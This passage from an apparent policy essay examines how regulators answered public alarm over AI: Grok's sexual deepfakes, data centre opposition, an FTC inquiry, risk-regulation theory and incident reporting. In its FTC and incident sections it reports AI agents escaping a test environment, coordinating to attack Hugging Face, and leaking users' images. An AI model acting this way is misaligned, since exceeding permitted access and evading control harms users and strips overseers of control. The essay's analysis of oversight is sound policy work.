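Regulators acted quickly. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and Malaysia restricted Grok nationwide. The UK Information Commissioner and the European Commission also began investigations.

X said by 15 January that it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of real people. Ofcom (2026) called that "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open. X also limited the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers and blocked intimate images of real people in countries where they are illegal, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. Because that block depends on the user's location, it does little to protect a woman in Britain from someone who makes an image of her in a country without such a law.

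In June 2026, after the public outcry, the magazine Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and instructions for getting round the restrictions were circulating publicly. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) also reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million in its stock market filing.

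On 23 November the attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia sued Musk companies over sexualised images, arguing that the companies left out safeguards on purpose, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Virginia alleges that SpaceX saw "a market opportunity for more profits". SpaceX disputes this account and says it takes protecting children seriously. If the states prove that the omission was deliberate, the early anger at the company will look more justified than it did on the evidence available then.

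Responsibility was unusually clear because one owner controlled both the tool that made the images and the network that spread them, although users typed the requests and some of them committed crimes. The outcry drew less attention to others doing the same thing. Smaller "nudification" apps had offered this service for years, but the harm to their victims had never caused a scandal of this size.

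### Data centres

Companies proposed very large data centres in many towns at about the same time, and residents learned of them from planning notices, so opposition has no single trigger. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a plan for a data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after local people objected.

Pollsters also recorded a swing in public opinion in Wisconsin. Marquette University's law school asked registered voters in October 2025, and again four months later, whether the benefits of large data centres outweigh the costs.

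| Wisconsin voters who say the costs are greater | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 53% | 55% |
| Independents | 55% | about 75% |
| Democrats | 56% | 85% |
| All | 55% | 70% |

With about 850 people in each poll, the margin of error for a change is about 5 points before weighting, so a 15-point rise is far more than chance would explain. In Marquette University's *Insight from the Marquette Law School Poll goes beyond election contests* (2026), the poll's director, Charles Franklin, called it "one of the most sudden changes in public opinion" in the poll's 14 years. The rise lasted, with The Center Square reporting 76% in July and 78% in August. Nationally, the share who thought the costs greater rose from 62% in January to 69% in April.

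Local opposition blocked or delayed 48 data centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes. Entrepreneur's *Americans Are Furiously Rebelling Against AI* cites this count, which includes both projects that will never be built and projects that will open a year late. Some opponents turned violent, and someone shot at a city councillor's door. In July 2026 New York paused data centre construction for a year, which gives officials time to measure the effects, though developers can meanwhile take their projects to neighbouring states.

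#### Electricity and water

People's most concrete fears are about electricity bills and water, and both can be checked against measurements. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. Data centres' effect on bills depends on where they are.

The clearest evidence for the fear comes from PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states. PJM pays power stations to be available at peak times, and customers cover the cost. The grid's independent monitor calculated that existing and forecast data centres accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total for the year that began in June 2025. The data centres' share is about $140 for each person PJM serves, although businesses pay part of it.

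Researchers at the Berkeley laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found the opposite pattern for the earlier period of 2019 to 2024. States where electricity demand grew fastest tended to have smaller price rises, because more customers shared the fixed cost of wires and power stations. Both findings can be right, since new demand lowers each customer's share of fixed costs while there is spare capacity, but raises prices when utilities have to build or compete for more.

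In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, the legislature's auditors concluded in 2024 that data centres were paying their full share of costs, but that further growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040. Most of Wisconsin lies outside PJM, so the $9.3 billion figure is not a guide to its voters' bills. Those bills will depend largely on how state regulators split the cost of new power plants between data centres and other customers.

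The case for worrying about water is weaker at the national level. The Berkeley laboratory estimated that data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons on site in 2023. The power stations that supplied them consumed about twelve times as much. The country withdraws about 322 billion gallons a day, so data centres' on-site use for the year equals less than an hour and a half of national withdrawals. This comparison somewhat understates their effect, because much of the water that others withdraw returns to rivers, while data centres evaporate much of theirs. A single large site can still strain a small town's wells in a dry summer, so the national figure is not a reliable guide to the effect of a particular proposal.

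#### Are data centres standing in for something else?

Electricity bills alone do not seem to explain the change in Wisconsin. Republicans pay the same rates as Democrats, but their share rose by two points while the Democrats' rose by 29. The Center Square's *Wisconsin voters believe data center costs not worth the benefit* (2025) reported that Franklin linked the parties' agreement in October 2025 to the issue being new and to candidates not having campaigned on it. The later gap seems to come from elite cues or from Democrats connecting data centres with technology executives close to President Trump, but the polls cannot separate these explanations.

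Entrepreneur also lists fear for jobs, worry about children and anger over costs among the reasons for the backlash. Data centres are one of the few parts of the AI industry that need a local council's permission. A parent who is angry about chatbots has no vote on how a company trains them, but can go to a planning meeting and help stop a data centre from being built.

Dislike of AI cannot be the only reason people oppose data centres. In October 2026 ABC News found that about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres nationally and that even more opposed one in their own community. Someone who objected only to AI would have little reason to mind a nearby data centre more than a distant one, so noise, land and bills must matter too. Pollsters could measure how much of the opposition is about AI by asking some respondents, chosen at random, about a factory of the same size and power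 demand instead.

Some of the public's blame has fallen on the wrong people. Developers choose the sites for data centres and press for quick approval, but utilities and state commissions decide who pays for new power stations. Town councillors, who have faced some of the fiercest anger, can reject a data centre but have no say over electricity rates.

### The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

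On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their closed environment and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September OpenAI revealed that AI agents had taken ChatGPT users' images from its training data and posted them to other websites at least 53 times. *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* (Deutscher, 2026) also describes agents that downloaded unpublished data from Australia's health statistics agency.

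Public alarm over AI peaked in September, after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had done badly in safety tests. The next day Trump had AI companies sign a pledge to police themselves, and on 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating them.

#### The legal basis

The FTC has no special power over AI. It relies on a law that forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Deception means misleading reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair only if it meets three conditions:

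- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Public anger can bring a practice to the agency's attention, but the agency must still prove injury or deception.

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Unlike the 2025 orders on children, they are a step towards a possible lawsuit. Each runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms* describes a similar marketing request in 2023, when the agency asked OpenAI for its advertising and its public claims about accuracy. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

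The law fits some incidents much better than others. Users whose pictures appeared on strangers' websites suffered an injury that few could have foreseen, although they could have opted out of having their chats used for training. Hugging Face is a company, so its case is less obviously about consumers. The largest fear of September 2026, that people might lose control of future models, would be very hard to address under a test that requires a likely injury.

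#### Anger, incidents or politics

By the FTC's account, neither the September anger nor the Hugging Face disclosure could have started its investigation. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports an FTC official's statement that the investigation was already under way before the OpenAI model went rogue. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates the launch to the summer. The FTC has an interest in seeming to have acted before the headlines, and it has not published the document that opened the investigation. If the date is right, older concerns such as children's use of chatbots are more likely to have prompted it. The Wall Street Journal had reported in September that the FTC planned to question AI companies about children's mental health.

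The inquiry's subpoenas, which included questions about security incidents, came after three months of disclosures and a month of alarm. Curi describes them as one of several steps by which the administration showed "a firm hand" with AI companies. Others included an order that all AI companies report and fix incidents immediately.

There is some evidence that politics also shaped the response. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs Trump's new task force on AI, so he is close to the president's policy. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports Ferguson's view that AI firms were trying to panic Americans into demanding rules that would keep out smaller competitors. In Kuran and Sunstein's terms, he was accusing the companies of being selfish availability entrepreneurs. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust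 Shield* adds that he doubted their sincerity because they wanted regulation and exemptions from competition law at the same time. A company that hoped to profit from panic is unlikely to have wanted a 50-page subpoena, but Ferguson's suspicion could be right about some firms and wrong about others.

Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. It received the FTC's demand for its executives' testimony on the day it pitched its shares to them, and Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, thought the timing seemed to support the warning. An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had also received demands, but did not name them. The dispute over Pentagon contracts is a reason to suspect that the government singled out Anthropic, but OpenAI, which had signed with the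 Pentagon, received the same subpoena.

It makes sense for the FTC to direct its inquiry at the developers, because they built the models and ran the tests. But both companies came under suspicion partly because they had looked for incidents and disclosed them. The FTC is also expected to scrutinise METR, a non-profit that helped OpenAI investigate the Hugging Face attack and that Anthropic hired to review its own incidents. The agency may only want METR's records, but if outside evaluators come to expect legal trouble, they may write less candid reports. Neither company has been charged with anything, so the documents the FTC is collecting will be the first real test of how serious the faults were.

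### Which risks got attention

The number of AI laws passed is a misleading measure of whether public anger changed lawmakers' priorities. Stanford's AI Index counted 49 state laws on AI in 2023 and 131 in 2024, while the National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that states enacted in 2025. The apparent fall from 2024 to 2025 is only a result of the two organizations defining an AI law differently. The public anger of 2025 and 2026 also cannot explain the rise in Stanford's count, which came earlier.

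Few state bills dealt with companion chatbots before 2025. Early in 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, was tracking nearly 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, and the consultancy MultiState counted more than 300 bills on data centres. Both subjects had recently angered constituents. By contrast, the campaign group Enough Abuse found that 45 states had already outlawed AI-made child abuse images by August 2025, months before the Grok scandal, so in America the scandal could mainly prompt enforcement rather than new laws.

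Introducing a bill takes a legislator little effort, and most bills fail. The Future of Privacy Forum tracked 210 bills affecting private AI companies in 2025, and about 20 passed. A surge of bills therefore shows what legislators want voters to notice, but only the bills that pass change what companies must do.

In an October 2026 poll, ABC News asked people which AI risks they considered high. Their answers provide a public ranking of dangers for comparison.

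| Risk | Share who call it high | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure systems | 73% | FTC subpoenas; orders to report incidents |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% | Mostly proposals to gather data |
| People losing the ability to decide without AI | 62% | Little beyond limits on minors' chatbots |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% | Little aimed at AI itself |

A series of hacking incidents could each be tied to a date and a company. Almost as many people worried about job losses, but these happen gradually, through individual hiring decisions. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Mark Warner in November 2025 would have required companies to report layoffs due to AI, but would have done little to prevent them. This limited response may be reasonable, since the evidence that AI has cut jobs is mixed and lawmakers may want to measure the effect first.

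Efforts to stop biased decisions by software fared worst. People whom a hiring program rejects unfairly usually never find out, so they cannot be angry about it. Colorado passed a broad law against such decisions in 2024, but in August 2025 its legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 after businesses objected. Weeks later, California passed its chatbot law.

Governments can also pass AI laws without public anger. California and New York both passed laws on the catastrophic risks of the most advanced models in 2025, when hardly any voters named AI as the country's main problem.

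#### Old drafts and new ones

Legislators passed some of these measures quickly because someone had written them earlier.

| Measure | When it was written | What the outcry changed |
|---|---|---|
| California's chatbot law | January 2025, after Garcia's lawsuit and before the Raines' | Gave a pending bill more support |
| Britain's crime of creating intimate images without consent | Passed in June 2025 | Ministers brought it into force in February 2026 |
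| The EU's ban on nudification tools | Early 2026, as an addition to changes proposed in November 2025 | Produced the ban |
| GUARD Act, a US Senate bill | October 2025, weeks after parents testified | Produced the bill |

California's legislators debated their bill for nine months before Newsom signed it, and the final law requires a few specific safeguards. The GUARD Act, by contrast, would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbot companies verify the age of every user, including adults. It may be the better policy, but its sponsors chose such a broad remedy within weeks of the testimony.

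A law drafted before a scandal may have been written with a different product in mind. Britain announced a ban on nudification tools in December 2025, just before the Grok scandal. Burton notes in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X* that people were soon asking whether the ban would cover a general-purpose system like Grok. Europe's ban came after the scandal, so its drafters knew about that case, but it did not begin to apply until December 2026, eleven months after the images appeared.

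Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed the ban. The Digital Services Act already obliges the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, and she argues that this duty should have helped to prevent the scandal. A new ban shows the public that officials have responded, while an investigation under an existing law may take years and end in a fine that few people notice. The ban also covers small apps, which are exempt from the Digital Services Act's strictest duties, but the Commission already had the power to act against X and had not finished using it.

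## How far officials should follow sudden public demands

Scholars of risk have long disagreed about how far governments should protect their decisions from sudden public pressure.

### The case for slowing officials down

Kuran and Sunstein want officials to be able to resist a sudden demand long enough to check the facts behind it, and to have time for dangers that nobody is angry about. They cite an estimate that the American government could save 60,000 more lives a year at no extra cost. They would add several safeguards to those that already exist, such as the requirement that a bill pass both chambers of Congress and the president's power to veto it.

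One safeguard is peer review, in which outside scientists check the evidence behind a proposed rule. Kuran and Sunstein think it might have contained the alarm over Love Canal if reviewers had worked quickly and their findings had been widely publicized. Reviewing the evidence in time would have been difficult, because the chromosome study leaked before the EPA's reviewers had seen it. Kuran and Sunstein also admit that reviewers may be afraid to question a popular claim, and suggest keeping their names secret.

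Kuran and Sunstein also recommend cost-benefit analysis, which they would have applied to the airport security measures that followed the crash of TWA Flight 800. Such an analysis had helped to defeat an American proposal to make young children fly in their own safety seats, by finding that the extra cost would push families into driving and so lead to more deaths. Kuran and Sunstein think most of the security measures would have failed the same test. But that judgement depended on the chance of a terrorist attack, which nobody could measure well, and hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people two years after their article appeared. The attack does not vindicate the measures, which had not stopped the hijackers, but it shows how much a cost-benefit analysis can depend on one uncertain number.

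For scares like the one over Alar, Kuran and Sunstein propose a public website listing the best estimate of each risk, preferably run by an independent body. A parent who had just seen the apple with the skull and crossbones could have looked up the EPA's much lower figure. The site would also publish anonymous surveys alongside surveys in which people gave their names. Kuran and Sunstein also propose a stronger White House review office that would repeat doubtful studies and correct false beliefs, which could have let officials reassure shoppers more forcefully. They concede that many people would never visit the site, and that growers might have had to give up Alar before any investigation was complete.

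They also propose a congressional committee to rank risks. They argue that it might have limited the size of Superfund and left more money for problems such as asthma. But a committee meeting in 1980 would not have had the finding about premature births, which came later.

Courts would be the last check, asking whether a regulation does more good than harm. In 1991 a federal court struck down an EPA ban on asbestos, partly because the agency had not considered evidence that banning it from brakes would cause more deaths than it prevented. Of the three cases, this test best fits the airport measures, and only those an agency adopted on its own authority. Superfund was an act of Congress, and shoppers stopped buying apples on their own.

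### Whose fears count

Sunstein later made a similar case for expert control in *Laws of Fear*. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) objected in *Fear of Democracy* that he treated the public as an "irrational weigher", someone who adds up risks badly. They proposed a "cultural evaluator" instead, someone whose view of a danger reflects the kind of society she wants. On this account, people who distrust big business will be readier than admirers of free enterprise to believe that a chatbot is harming children.

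Kahan and colleagues argue that their model better explains why experts disagree with one another and why conflicts over risk become so intense. It also makes cost-benefit analysis look less neutral, because if a fear expresses a value, an agency that overrules the fear also overrules the value. Officials can tell Instagram users how often strangers misused their photos, but they have no special expertise on whether strangers should have needed permission.

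Kahan and colleagues also offer what they think may be the best defence of Sunstein's programme. People who fight over risk are often fighting over whose way of life the law will endorse, and a dry calculation may keep the law out of that fight.

Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that culture is a product of faulty reasoning rather than an alternative to it, because people absorb beliefs about danger from those around them. He thought a democratic government should respond to people's values but not to their factual mistakes. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that worldviews shape experts' assessments as well as the public's, and that a genuine commitment to democracy "forbids simply dismissing such perceptions".

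A later experiment made Sunstein's remedy look harder to apply. It found that people who were good with numbers were more politically divided than others about gun control data. Kahan recalled in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) that his "motivated numeracy" paper, which reported the experiment, grew out of this dispute. Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success, but it gives reason to doubt that skilled analysts are free of the problem.

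The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Kuran and Sunstein had already accepted that people may reasonably object more to one risk than to another that kills just as many. Cases are hard when an objection combines a value with a factual belief. Officials can often separate the two by asking whether people would still object if the company's facts were right, and a deliberative poll is a better place to ask than a comment thread. A parent who poured away apple juice would probably have kept it if she had believed the EPA's estimate, but SAG-AFTRA would still have wanted an opt-in if nobody had misused a photo.

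#### Insulated from whom?

Companies may still lobby an agency regularly even if voters can't influence it. Kuran and Sunstein expected lobbyists to target the risk committee they proposed, and hoped that publishing its rankings would reveal any favouritism. They were more tentative about laws in twelve states that let food producers sue people who knowingly spread falsehoods about their products. Texas beef producers sued the television host Oprah Winfrey under one of these laws and lost. Kuran and Sunstein thought such laws were at least as likely to do good as harm, but admitted that fear of a lawsuit could silence people who know of a real danger.

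Companies and politicians can dismiss a warning without disproving it, as some did when California tried to regulate advanced AI. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the largest AI developers to commission yearly outside audits and to be able to shut down their models. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, some technology leaders called the bill's premise "science fiction", and eight of California's members of Congress wrote that its concerns were hypothetical. Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that industry lobbying had weakened that bill as well.

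After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that the critics who had called him and his allies "doomers" had been wrong. The incident refutes the claim that such behaviour was science fiction, but it does not show that SB 1047 would have prevented it. Wiener was also running for Congress when he made these remarks. Two of the eight members of Congress said they did not regret their opposition, and one of them, Ro Khanna, argued that the federal government should regulate AI instead.

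Independent experts are also scarce. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, advised California on carrying out SB 53. Since then, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, another has moved to the state office that receives companies' incident reports, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. Nothing suggests that these moves affected the advice, but a government that leaves decisions to experts will often be choosing among people the companies also want to hire.

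### The cost of a false alarm and the cost of a miss

Officials can't wait for certainty, because waiting has a cost too. Let p be the probability that a fault is serious. C is what a measure costs if the fault turns out to be minor, and L is the net harm it would have prevented if the fault is serious. Acting loses (1 − p) × C on average, and not acting loses p × L, so acting is better when:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

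For the earlier inquiry, which cost 1 and saved 8, C is 1 and L is 7, so the rule gives the same threshold of 1/8.

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Act when the chance of a serious fault exceeds |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 4 times as high | 20% |
| 9 times as high | 10% |
| 99 times as high | 1% |

Officials can take a course between obeying the public and ignoring it, because each possible measure has its own drawbacks. Suppose people are angry about a chatbot feature, and the regulator has three options. The figures are invented.

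| Measure | C | L | Better than doing nothing above | Best choice when the chance is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand a report | 1 | 9 | 10% | 10% to 22.5% |
| Suspend the feature for a month | 10 | 40 | 20% | 22.5% to 50% |
| Withdraw it for good | 60 | 90 | 40% | above 50% |

An outcry with a likelihood ratio of 2 raised the chance of a serious failure from 10% to 18%, which is enough to justify a report but not a suspension. The outcry from users who copied one another raised it to 38%, enough to justify a suspension. If a month of the fault did twice as much harm, L for the suspension would be 80 and its threshold would fall to 11%, so the weaker outcry would also justify one. Keeping the feature available during a review is therefore a decision with its own expected harm.

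The rule also helps with the dispute over expertise. The probability is a factual matter, and a large crowd may have very little evidence about it. C and L depend on how much people mind each kind of harm, so officials have much more reason to listen to the public about those.

C must include any harm the measure itself causes. Sunstein (2005) points out in *Precautions against What?* that precautions create hazards of their own, so nobody can be cautious about everything. Germany's nuclear exit is an example, if the estimates of deaths from the extra air pollution are right. L must count only the harm the measure would prevent, which matters a great deal for the largest fears. If extinction were 1,000 times as bad as the cost of a pause, and the pause would certainly prevent it, the threshold would be 0.1%. Even the forecasters' 0.38% is above that, so public alarm would not change the decision.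 If the pause removed only one-hundredth of the danger, the threshold would be about 9%, above the experts' 3%. The argument would then mainly be about whether the pause works, which an opinion poll can't settle.

### Measures that gain information or time

Ziosi and her co-authors describe an "evidence dilemma" in which regulating early may lock in a bad policy and regulating late may leave people exposed to harm. Several kinds of measures are meant to reduce this problem, and they help with different parts of a regulator's task.

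#### Incident reports

Mandatory reports mainly help officials learn that a problem exists without waiting for public anger. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. Members of the public can also submit reports. The state will publish anonymised summaries from 2027, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

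The law's first big test went badly. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, a state official said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke that, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Officials would need an investigation to check whether an event met all those conditions, but the report is supposed to come first. New York and Illinois copied this definition. The European Union's AI Act also defines a serious incident mainly by the harm that results, so it could exclude near misses too.

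If a law requires companies to report only a narrow set of failures, the absence of a report is almost no evidence that a failure was minor. Suppose 10% of failures are serious and companies never report minor ones. If the law caught 90% of the serious failures, the absence of a report would lower the chance that a failure was serious from 10% to about 1%. If it caught only 10% of them, the chance would still be about 9%. A regulator reassured by the lack of a report would then respond more slowly to a justified public alarm. Otherwise, waiting for reports does little harm when an alarm is justified, because officials can act in the meantime.

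Arnold and Llerena would require reports of anything likely to change the government's understanding of a risk, including events inside a company before it releases a model. They also want regulators to be able to ask follow-up questions, since existing laws require little more than a date and a short summary. So that companies don't avoid looking for faults, they suggest anonymous, combined reports. Similarly, American pilots have long been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to a system that NASA runs, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for honest errors they report promptly.

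#### Independent investigation

An investigation is better than a company's report for finding out what caused a failure and who could have prevented it. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents but can't write rules or impose fines, and nobody can use its conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Airlines and manufacturers therefore risk less by helping its investigators.

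After the crash of TWA Flight 800, the NTSB took four years to conclude that vapour in a fuel tank had exploded, probably because of a short circuit. The public had been right to worry about flying on such aircraft but wrong to suspect terrorists, and the security measures that followed did nothing about fuel tanks. Passengers could have been protected before the investigation ended, because within five months of the crash the NTSB had recommended ways to make the vapour less dangerous. But it had no power to enforce its recommendations, and the aviation regulator did not require airlines to fit systems for this until 2008.

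Nobody has equivalent powers over AI. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI let them in. They found that about 1,200 AI agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. However, Mission Local reported that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities weeks before that period began. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded, so their report could establish little about what the company should have done.

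California has instead gone to court over who was responsible. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had subpoenaed OpenAI by early October, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A court can force a company to hand over documents that a guest investigator would never see. But a company facing a lawsuit has good reason to tell investigators as little as possible, which is the problem the aviation model is meant to avoid.

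#### Expiry dates

An expiry date affects only the remedy. It requires lawmakers to decide again after the anger has passed, but they will have no new information unless someone collects it in the meantime.

Expiry dates on laws passed after a shock have a mixed record. Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Congress may have decided this after careful thought, but officials who give up a power also risk being blamed for the next attack.

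When public alarm is justified, an expiry date can also end the protection while the danger remains. Taxes on the oil and chemical industries paid for much of Superfund until Congress let them lapse at the end of 1995. It did not bring them back until 2021 and 2022, although many waste sites still needed cleaning up. Expiry dates may also lead companies to put off spending money to comply, if they expect a rule to lapse.

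#### Pauses with a review

A pause prevents harm while officials find out whether a problem exists and how large it is, but it gives them no information by itself. It is the most valuable of these measures when an alarm is right, but it also causes the largest losses when the alarm is false.

Italy tried a temporary pause in the spring of 2023, when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and ChatGPT became unavailable there. The authority then published conditions for ChatGPT's return, including an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI met enough of them for the service to come back after about four weeks. The pause quickly led to specific changes, but people in Italy lost access to ChatGPT in the meantime. The pause also did not show how much harm the old practices had done.

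Companies can also pause their own work. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that its Astra model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and that the company had paused some internal work until its security controls were stronger. That condition was sensible, but OpenAI set it and would decide when it had been met.

California may take over some of those decisions. In September, amid alarm over the escaped models, Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting proposals, published on 18 November, would require independent testing throughout a model's development, let the state limit AI systems that design their own successors, and let it order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s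 nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The testing should give officials a better estimate of p in the threshold rule before they have to decide on a shutdown.

Officials who can order a pause should decide in advance what finding would end it, who will make that finding, and by when. During an outcry, an official who lifts a pause will take the blame if something goes wrong soon afterwards, but will get little credit for the benefits users regain.
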